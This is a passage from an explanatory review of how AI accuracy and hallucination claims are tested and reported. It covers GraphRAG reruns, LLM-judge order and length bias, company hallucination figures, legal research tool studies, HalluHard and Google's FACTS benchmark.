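These results show that readers can't rank the five methods by their published gains, but they don't show that the methods are useless. The common comparison used one small model, shorter training than the original papers and a lower-compute technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The researchers trained each method once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. FLAME was at a particular disadvantage because it is meant to train a model on that model's own answers, but the comparison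 used answers from an older Llama model and from people.

### GraphRAG and plain retrieval

A second group of reruns concerns GraphRAG, a family of retrieval systems. While plain retrieval searches passages directly, GraphRAG searches a knowledge graph, a network of people, places, concepts and the relations between them that a language model has extracted from the passages. This should help with questions that draw on many parts of a collection.

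*LightRAG* (2024) introduced one of the best-known versions. A language model wrote 125 questions for each of four collections, mostly of textbooks. GPT-4o-mini then compared LightRAG's answer to each question with a rival's and chose the better one. LightRAG beat plain retrieval on 60% to 85% of the questions. There was no answer key, so these win rates measure the judge's preference, not accuracy.

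In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) re-examined this kind of test. Under the existing procedure, LightRAG beat plain retrieval by 72% to 28% in one comparison. When the researchers controlled for the order and length of the answers, plain retrieval came out slightly ahead.

They demonstrated both effects by comparing two runs of LightRAG on the same questions, which should have led to a tie. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the win rates by more than 30 points, because the judge favoured whichever answer came first. With order controlled, the longer answer led by more than 50 points in win rate when it was only 25 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of a word), though the answers averaged about 200 tokens. When one run's answers were both first and longer, GPT-4o-mini preferred them by 90% to 10%, and four other judges showed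 the same bias.

In the corrected procedure, the system with the shorter answer rewrites it to match the length of the other. The judge then scores the pair in both orders, and the researchers average the scores and allow ties. They repeat the whole comparison 25 times because a single round can mislead. In five rounds between plain retrieval and the FastGraphRAG system, each won twice and one round was a tie.

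The length control is open to question because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Making the other system write more could remove that advantage or pad a concise answer. The researchers also discarded the 15% of pairs whose lengths they could not match. But a lead that depends on 25 extra tokens is unlikely to reflect much extra information.

It is less clear how much answer order affected LightRAG's published results. Zeng and colleagues write that the original evaluation always put LightRAG's answer first, but *LightRAG* states that its developers alternated the order. If they did, the advantage of coming first would have largely cancelled out, but any advantage from length would have remained.

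### Questions the documents could not answer

Zeng and colleagues also criticise the questions. They describe a procedure in which a language model writes questions after seeing only the beginning and end of each document. When they applied it to a Harry Potter novel, it produced questions about how to predict box office success and how J.K. Rowling's style differs from Rick Riordan's. Neither has an answer in the novel. Many of the others were about minor characters from the opening pages, such as Mr Dursley.

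If the documents don't contain the answer, better retrieval can't help much, and the judge can assess little except style and length. The researchers therefore wrote new questions from specific parts of a knowledge graph and the matching passages. Forty participants rated a sample of the old and new questions on whether the book could answer them. The new questions averaged 4.4 out of 5 and the old ones 2.9.

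LightRAG did no better than plain retrieval, even though the questions were written using a graph, which could favour systems that search graphs. On a collection of agricultural texts, its win rate was 39% in the rerun, compared with 67.6% in its own paper. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the rerun allowed ties and used different questions. Across three collections, plain retrieval led LightRAG by less than 8 points on average, while using about a fifth as many tokens per question. FastGraphRAG did best overall, with only a small lead over plain retrieval.

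### Other reruns of GraphRAG

Tests with reference answers avoid the problem of answer order. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) ran plain retrieval and several graph-based systems with the same language model and passage length. On Natural Questions, where one passage usually contains the answer, plain retrieval scored 64.8, against 63.0 for the best graph-based system. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, the best graph-based system led by 63.0 to 60.0.

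Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose between summaries, and reversing the order of the summaries sometimes reversed the result. Order also affected the newer GPT-5.4, but less. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) guards against this by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the judge picks the same system both times.

Other evidence is more favourable to LightRAG. *ASTRA-QA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored answers against a fixed list of topics that a good answer should cover. Three versions of LightRAG scored 39.7 to 49.5, compared with 31.0 for plain retrieval. The grader scored each answer separately, so the order of the answers could not affect the result. However, 26% to 29% of LightRAG's answers included a topic from a list of plausible but unsupported ones, compared with 21% for plain retrieval.

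LightRAG's lead also depends on the mix of questions. Nearly half asked for a summary of a single document. On those, LightRAG scored 45 to 57 and plain retrieval scored 15, though plain retrieval received only ten passages, which may be too few to summarise a long document. Plain retrieval beat all three versions of LightRAG on questions that compared two things and on questions about events over time. A team that needs summaries could reasonably choose LightRAG on this evidence, but the overall average is a poor guide for teams that don't.

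### How the original claims have lasted

LightRAG's developers don't appear to have answered the re-evaluation publicly. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025), reports "considerable improvements in retrieval accuracy and efficiency". The project's code page (HKUDS, *LightRAG*) lists updates up to July 2026 and still has the claim that LightRAG "consistently outperforms" plain retrieval above the original table of win rates. Since that test, the software has changed to combine graph search with plain retrieval by default, so the table doesn't describe the current product or a current baseline.

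Later developers have also adopted the test. *PathRAG* (2025) follows LightRAG's settings and reports that its method gave a more comprehensive answer than plain retrieval on 58% to 69% of questions, depending on the collection. LightRAG's paper reported 61% to 84% on the same measure, so a reader comparing the two papers would probably choose LightRAG. But *PathRAG* also compared the two systems directly, and its method won on all six collections.

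## Company accuracy claims and independent tests of the products

AI companies also report gains over a baseline, usually their own previous model. Amatya and colleagues could rerun five training methods because the test sets were public. But companies often use private tests, so outsiders have to test the finished products on other questions.

### What companies disclose

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical document published with the model, Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested this on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported error.

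OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Like other tests built from models' failures, this one may be unfair to the older model, and OpenAI's card doesn't give the number of reported errors that came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting repeats of the reported error favours a new model even more, because it could make as many mistakes as the old one, but different ones. The test also leaves out errors that users didn't notice.

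OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from October 2026, list only this test under the heading of hallucinations.

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a different rate for Astra, 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite its name, this benchmark may not measure factuality. It appears in a table of alignment results, and the ratio of the two rates roughly matches the announcement's claim that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. If that claim comes from the same test, the test counts false statements about what the model can do, such as claiming to have opened a file it can't open, rather than factual errors such as the wrong date for a battle.

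The rates also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. The first copies gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a copy from later that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original figures were back. Astra's reported improvement therefore went from 66% to 79% and back.

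OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the particular run. This explanation is plausible, but noise of that size is as large as Astra's whole error rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 100 items, the margin of error on a rate of 4.2% would be about 4 points, and with 5,000 it would be about half a point.

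The table compares OpenAI's two tests with one from Anthropic and one from Google. The details of Anthropic's test come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| | OpenAI, user-flagged conversations | OpenAI, internal hallucination benchmark | Anthropic, 100Q-Hard | Google, SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and date | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
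| Questions | Conversations with a reported error | Not stated | Anthropic's own set | Public set |
| Number of questions | Not stated | Not stated | 100, judging by the name | 1,000 |
| Web search | Not stated | Not stated | No | No |
| Baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Earlier Claude models | Gemini 2.5 Pro and rivals' models |
| Can outsiders run it? | No | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic reported results on SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience alongside those from its private set, which gives readers some results they can check. Anthropic scores factual questions by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. A model with 60 right and 20 wrong gets the same 40 points as one with 45 right and 5 wrong, so readers need both counts to know how often a model gives a wrong answer.

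xAI's figures show how misleading it can be to compare private tests. In November 2025 the company reported a hallucination rate of 4.22% for Grok 4.1 on information-seeking questions from its users, down from 12.09% for an earlier Grok model. These are almost exactly OpenAI's figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the questions were different and the two companies may not even have been measuring the same kind of error.

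OpenAI's announcement gives no rival scores on the hallucination benchmark. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to medical professionals, OpenAI ran Anthropic's Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Forlini found that the scores of two Claude models rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points between versions of the announcement. A company that runs its rivals' models has to choose their settings, which can change scores by a point or two.

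### Fewer errors than the previous model

Companies often report how much a model improved on an earlier one without giving either model's error rate. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of sourced claims, includes OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. The claimed reduction was 37.3% on conversations in which users had reported errors. In its June 2026 summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

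If the old model's error rate is e and the reduction is r, the new rate is

e × (1 − r)

A 52.5% reduction in error rate could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%. If a rival's error rate on the same prompts were 5%, the new model would be worse than the rival in the first case and better in the second. A buyer can't tell from the percentage alone which model to choose, or whether either is accurate enough to use.

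"Fewer hallucinated claims" could also refer to the number of false claims rather than the share of claims that are false. A model that wrote answers half as long, with the same share of false claims, would then make 50% fewer hallucinated claims.

The size of a reduction depends on the older model used as the baseline and on the unit of measurement. AIgazine reports results for three of OpenAI's models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader that could search the web assessed the answers. The reductions below are calculated from those results.

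| Model | Claims that were wrong | GPT-5.2's reduction | Responses with a major error | GPT-5.2's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 27% | 7.3% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 47% | 8.8% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | | 5.8% | |

OpenAI could accurately have advertised a 21%, 27%, 34% or 47% reduction in errors. The larger figures use GPT-5.1 as the baseline, which was less accurate than the model before it. The absolute error rates are more informative, but they also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. A response with seven claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, would contain an error about 5.5% of the time. Most users care whether the response they are reading contains a serious error, so the 5.8% per-response rate is closer to what they need to know.

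Readers also can't combine these reductions across releases to measure long-term progress. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores from earlier system cards generally can't be compared with new ones because tests and graders change.

### PersonQA

OpenAI never released the questions in PersonQA, an older test of publicly available facts about people. In April 2025 the company reported that its new model o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions, about twice the rate of the older o1.

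| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Wrong, as a share of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The last two columns are calculated by assuming that OpenAI's two rates are shares of all questions and that the rest were abstentions. If so, o3 gave more correct and more wrong answers than o1, largely because it declined far fewer questions. Candid.Technology reports that OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying o3 makes more claims overall, but called for more research into the cause. Fewer abstentions don't explain the whole increase in wrong answers, because o3 was also wrong more often when it did answer.

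On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 51% for o3 and 44% for o1, a much smaller gap than on PersonQA. o3 may have been particularly weak on questions about people, or the PersonQA questions may have been unusual in some other way. Outsiders could not examine this because they could not read the questions.

OpenAI published results from PersonQA, its private test, that made its new model look worse. Private tests don't always favor the company that runs them, but readers can't tell when they do.

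### SimpleQA scores from search companies

Companies that sell search tools often advertise their results on the public benchmark SimpleQA. In February 2025, Perplexity announced that its Deep Research product had scored 93.9%, far above leading models. Most well-known SimpleQA scores at the time, such as GPT-4o's 38.2%, came from models answering from memory, so a large lead over them mainly shows that Perplexity's product could search.

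Rivals that can search the web score about as well. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites 90% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have faults, so there is little room left for improvement. A lead of a point or two could come from how each system's grader treated the faulty questions.

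Advertised scores also come from separate company runs, which differ in the model that writes the answers and in how long the system may search. Even when Miroyan and colleagues gave ten search systems the same questions, the scores barely distinguished them. A lead on SimpleQA is therefore very weak evidence that one of these products is more accurate than another.

### Legal research tools

The best-known independent test of company claims is of legal research tools. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters had said its tools avoided hallucinations by answering from its legal databases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested the products in 2024 and published the study, *Hallucination-Free?*, in a journal in 2025.

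The researchers wrote just over 200 questions and registered their plan before running the test, so they couldn't drop awkward questions or change the scoring after seeing the results. Some questions covered ordinary legal research, others depended on a recent change in the law, and others contained a false premise, such as a mistaken description of a judge's position. People graded the answers, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals, and correct statements without a supporting citation, as incomplete.

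| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 17% |

GPT-4, without access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The legal products hallucinated less often, but none was close to free of hallucinations. With about 200 questions, the margins of error are 5 to 7 points, too small to account for Westlaw's higher rate.

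Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which had tested Ask Practical Law AI on questions better suited to Westlaw. The researchers replied that the company had not given them access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, though it also gave accurate answers more often.

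Thomson Reuters said that its own testing showed an accuracy of about 90%, and that the study included many questions its customers would rarely ask. The researchers did deliberately include difficult questions, so the study's 33% error rate may not be what a typical lawyer would see. But Thomson Reuters did not publish its test, so nobody outside the company could check whether its questions were more typical or just easier.

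LexisNexis responded that its "hallucination-free" promise covered linked citations, not the accuracy of every answer. A link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it, so an answer could meet the promise and still mislead a lawyer. Many buyers would probably have understood the promise more broadly.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues reused many of the Stanford questions in HalluHard, a test of general-purpose models. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions from papers and guidelines published before the models' training ended. Another language model, playing the user, asks two follow-up questions, and every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

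To save money, the researchers graded only some of the 950 conversations for each model. They sampled 100 conversations in each of the three non-programming subjects and up to five claims from each response. In programming, they graded whole responses from all 200 conversations and looked for invented packages, imports and functions. The table shows the percentages they counted as hallucinations.

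| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the configurations tested, at 30.2%. This figure averages three rates for claims and one for responses, so it isn't the share of conversations that contained a hallucination. That share would probably be much higher, because each conversation contains many claims.

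The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the HalluHard result as incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. But outside programming, HalluHard measures whether a claim is faithful to its cited source, not whether the claim is true. An LLM judge follows each citation, reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails.

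This judge can catch an invented paper, or a real paper cited for invented findings, which a reader would miss without opening the paper. It can't detect that the source itself is wrong or that a newer guideline has replaced it. It also counts a true claim as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong source. The software extracts only claims with a reference, so claims without one aren't checked. The share of false claims could therefore be higher or lower than the reported rate.

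The rates without search are especially hard to interpret as factuality, because a model citing papers from memory may know a fact without remembering where it appeared. On the research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose source did not support them from 83.9% to 29.5%. Much of that improvement probably comes from the model being able to read the sources it cites.

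Search did not help in every field. GPT-5.2's error rate in law and Opus 4.5's in programming were slightly higher with it. Fan and colleagues also found that GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. They suggest that this partly explains Opus 4.5's lower error rate, since many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from search results.

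To test the judge, two postgraduates labelled about 120 claims from ten research responses. The judge agreed with them on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and they agreed with each other on 92.5%. If the judge were wrong on 12% of all claims, always in the same direction, a measured rate of 30% could correspond to a true rate as low as 18% or as high as 42%. The sample is too small and too concentrated in one subject to narrow that range much.

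Results also vary with the reasoning effort setting. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on the legal questions was 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Fan and colleagues used medium, the default, in their main results. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort in its Astra announcement. Under that rule, GPT-5.2's legal hallucination rate would have been 25.7%, almost 8 points lower than at the default setting.

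HalluHard is independent of the companies whose models it tests, and its questions and code are public, so others can repeat the test. The researchers left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned. The models tested date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better, so the 30.2% figure is not an estimate for current products. The clearest result is that two leading models with search often cited sources that did not support what they wrote, even though earlier results suggest both would have scored above 90% on SimpleQA.

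### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. The two sides settled in September 2024.

A rate that low is very hard to establish. To put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 independent summaries with no errors, checked by graders who missed nothing. The rate also depends on which errors the company considers serious enough to call "critical".

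The settlement carried no fine. It required Pieces to define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces also had to tell customers about the product's limits and potentially harmful uses. The company denied wrongdoing and said that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's announcement misdescribed the agreement. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the rate was accurate.

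In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, had advertised 98% accuracy although independent testing found 53% on general text. According to the commission, the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence. Although the tool did not answer factual questions, the dispute was similarly about whether a high score on one kind of material supported a claim about all kinds.

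### Why companies keep tests private

Companies have good reasons for not publishing every test question. Real conversations are more relevant to customers than trivia, and OpenAI can use them to find the errors people run into. But users may have written about their health, work or family, and removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. Publishing the conversations could harm the people who reported the errors.

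Private questions also can't leak into training data through the public web. OpenAI's cybersecurity results suggest how much leakage can matter. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that asks models to exploit known software flaws. Because models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built an internal version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so leakage may not explain the whole drop, but the public scores alone would have made both models look much more capable.

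Keeping test questions private protects them from leaking to outsiders, but the company's own developers can still adjust a model after seeing which test conversations it fails, or train it on similar ones. The score will then rise faster than accuracy in ordinary use. Concerns about privacy and leaks also don't explain why a company would withhold the number of questions, the grader's identity or the margin of error, since none of these reveals anything about a user or gives away an answer.

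## Disclosure and held-out testing

Academic researchers also leave out details that readers need, and several surveys have counted how often.

### How common the gaps are

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers for keywords, used GPT-4o mini to screen the 2,189 matches, and had 29 experts read the remaining papers. The benchmarks cover many abilities besides factuality, including reasoning and coding.

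| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The builders wrote at least some questions by hand | 43.3% |
| A language model generated at least some questions | 31.2% |
| The builders drew at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| The builders used only data that was readily available | 12.3% |
| The paper compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| The paper used margins of error or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

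The last row shows a fault, because about five papers in six gave readers no way to tell whether one model's lead over another was larger than chance. Writing your own questions, which the first two rows cover, is a reasonable choice. The percentages are approximate because when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review omits tests that companies published without peer review.

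*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the scores, the database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt. Only 1.8% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 52% of cases. Some settings may be missing from the database rather than from the original reports, but gaps in the database are less likely to explain why so few pairings had results from more than one party.

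Less evidence is available for medical RAG systems. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) covered 128 highly cited studies, 11 (8.6%) of them medical. It excluded 2,867 records for having too few citations, a rule that would remove most small clinical evaluations. Its table of study characteristics lists each system's datasets and components but not its baseline. These surveys therefore don't show how typical the closed-book baselines in the hepatitis C and LiverTox studies are of medical research.

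### Independent keys, equal access and separate labels

Checking answers against the source a system used gives the system credit for repeating that source's mistakes. The remedy is to build the answer key from documents the system hasn't read. This is expensive in medicine, because specialists have to find and read those documents, and the key may be only partly independent if both sources summarise the same papers, as a database and a textbook might. There is good evidence that independence matters. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, the judges caught most of the planted errors by consulting passages the systems hadn't read.

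A same-access baseline takes much less work, often just pasting the system's documents into its rival's prompt. It stops a system from getting credit for documents that its rival wasn't given. In the hepatitis C study, such a baseline reduced the final system's lead from 56 points to 32. Cheng and colleagues applied the same principle to the search part of Google's FACTS suite, where every model uses the Brave search engine and receives the same description of it. The scores then measure how well each model uses Brave, which may differ from how well a company's product works with its own search engine.

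Labeling false and unverifiable claims separately keeps gaps in the evidence from counting as errors by the system. In Saeed and Razniewski's check of GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, a single "unsupported" label would have produced an apparent error rate of 32%, although the evidence contradicted only 1.2% of the claims. The drawback is that the true accuracy can then be given only as a range. Bang and colleagues use both labels in HalluLens but then count unverifiable answers as hallucinations, reasoning that every question has an answer in its source page. That is defensible for short questions from a known page, but it would unfairly penalize a long answer that goes beyond the page.

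### Questions from outside the documents

Test questions from people who haven't seen the system's documents avoid two faults: borrowing the documents' wording and always having an answer. The 29-to-37-point gap in the Warsaw chatbot's search scores is the largest effect of any remedy here, although wording may not be the only cause. Real questions take work to collect, and many are vague or depend on personal details.

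Bean and colleagues recommend drawing test questions at random, or drawing a fixed number from each type, and note that a small, well-designed set can be more informative than a large one. To show why sampling matters, they give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles awkward numbers.

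### Private, blind and fresh questions

A private split is a part of the test that the organisers never publish. It protects against leaks and against developers who tune a system to the questions. However, outsiders can't check the private answers, and the protection is incomplete because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. If the organisers assign questions to the public and private parts at random, the two parts should be about equally difficult, so a gap between a model's scores on them is better evidence of leakage than Astra's drop on newer software flaws.

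A third party can hold the whole answer key, which prevents developers from building it into their systems, as Crucible's developers did on purpose. At TREC, the organisers send out new questions, teams return their systems' answers, and assessors grade them. But grading by people is slow. Dietz (2026) writes in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that assessors once had to match every required fact to every answer by hand, which discouraged others from adopting the method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, started another blind testing programme in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will begin with models that interpret images, so it doesn't yet help buyers of systems that answer from documents.

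HalluLens generates new questions for each run, so nobody can memorise them in advance. Its software picks 5,000 Wikipedia pages, 500 from each of ten levels of prominence, and chooses one section from each page. A language model writes a question from the section, then answers it in a separate step. The software discards questions that can't be answered from the section and those whose answers exceed ten words.

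The scores were stable across three runs with different questions. The standard deviation averaged less than 1.01 points, and the models ranked in the same order each time. For a model that gets half of 5,000 questions right, chance alone would produce a deviation of about 0.7 points. But Bang and colleagues didn't test whether models score lower on fresh questions than on leaked ones, and stable scores aren't evidence that they do. In a sample of the generated answers, they found 97.2% correct. At that rate, each run contains about 140 wrong answers, and these differ from run to run, so nobody can gradually correct the answer key.

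Using new questions also doesn't prevent answers from being checked against their own source. HalluLens takes both its questions and its answers from Wikipedia. This suits its purpose of testing whether models stay consistent with text they probably saw in training, but a chatbot that searches Wikipedia could read the same source the answer key came from.

### Checking graders and releasing answers

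Using several LLM judges limits the influence of any one of them, but they can all make the same mistake. Only a comparison with human verdicts shows how often they do. Dietz warns that people who see a machine's proposed answer first tend to approve it, which makes their verdicts less reliable. In Dietz's prototype, a specialist decides which facts a good answer must, should or must not contain, and a language model only tidies the wording and looks for those facts in the answers. The paper doesn't test whether the tool produces better rankings.

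Releasing each system's answer and grade for every question has little downside if the questions are already public. It lets readers find grading mistakes and makes comparisons more precise. Suppose one system gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and another gets 78%. From those totals alone, the margin of error on the 2-point lead is about 3.6 points. If the released grades show 40 questions that only the first system got right and 20 that only the second got right, the margin shrinks to 1.5 points, and the lead is unlikely to be chance.

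### FACTS, from 2024 to now

Google's FACTS combines more of these remedies than most tests. It began in December 2024 with one part, which Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction to use only that document. A response counts as accurate if the document supports every claim that needs support and the response addresses the request. This measures faithfulness. Google added three more parts in December 2025:

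| Part | Task | Public items | Private items | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Answer from a supplied document | 860 | 859 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| Parametric | Answer from memory | 1,052 | 1,052 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Search | Answer with the shared search tool | 890 | 994 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Multimodal | Answer questions about images | 711 | 811 | An automated judge, not named |

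The overall FACTS Score averages the four parts, so it mixes faithfulness with factuality. It also counts some incomplete answers and all abstentions as failures. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 68.8% therefore doesn't mean it got facts wrong 31% of the time.

The 2024 results show that public and private scores can differ without leakage. Averaged over the three judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the public half and 76.9% on the private half, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.5% and 70.9%. For the other seven models, the two halves differed by about 2 points at most. Leaked prompts can't explain the two large gaps, because all nine models existed before Google released the public half. Someone who saw a similar gap today might easily mistake it for leakage. For the newer suite, Cheng and colleagues report only the combined score for the two halves, which hides any gap.

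Google compared its Grounding judges with human labels on 402 responses in 2024 and 320 in 2025. The table gives the results for the judges and instructions Google selected. The 2025 figures are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Grounded responses it accepted | Ungrounded responses it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 95% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 89% | 45% |
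| GPT-4o (2024) | 83% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 73% | 32% |

These judges miss many errors. In the 2025 sample, accepting every response would have matched the human labels 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5, though it would have caught no errors. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, a Grounding score of 70% would correspond to a true rate of about 78%, and a score of 62% to about 56%. These corrections are very rough because the sample contained only 68 ungrounded responses, but they suggest that the published scores understate the differences between models.

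Jacovi and colleagues also found that judges rated their own company's models 3.23% higher on average than other models. Part of that gap could reflect real differences in quality, but they used several judges to reduce any bias. Parametric and Search each rely on a single Gemini judge. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the models ranked in the same order as with the single judge.

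### A competitor as referee

The main objection to FACTS is that Google runs it and Google's models lead it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-generated and lightly edited summary for journalists, says that "when the referee is also a competitor, healthy skepticism is warranted." Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) partly addresses this by assigning the private sets, the testing and the leaderboard to Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. But Google owns Kaggle, so all three remain within the same company.

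The design doesn't entirely favour Google. For Search, the builders discarded questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and they built some subsets from questions that earlier Gemini models had failed even with search. Of the 15 models tested on this part, Gemini 3 Pro came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro thirteenth and Gemini 2.5 Flash last. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors on Search than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the filtering probably made Gemini 2.5 Pro look worse than it would have on neutral questions. On Grounding, which had no such filter, Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

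Parametric has a different weakness. Google used five open-weight models to select the hard questions, so that no commercial model under test would be at a disadvantage, but Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers, and the human annotators saw each draft before checking it. Dietz warns against this order of work. The annotators could consult the whole web, and three of them checked every question, but if they approved a plausible mistake, later Gemini models might be more likely than others to repeat it. OpenAI's second annotators for SimpleQA answered without seeing the proposed answer, and Google could have done the same.

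The likely biases are too small to explain Gemini 3 Pro's 18-point lead over Grok 4 on Parametric, but they could change the order of lower-ranked models with close scores. Google's models still led in March 2026, when a newsletter by Doroshenko listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first on both Search (85.6%) and Parametric (78.9%). An organisation with no model of its own could resolve much of the dispute by auditing a sample of the private answers and regrading the leading models' responses.

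### The properties behind TRIVIA+

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, propose seven properties for tests of hallucination detectors, which are programs that flag unsupported statements in another system's answers. Such a test should have:

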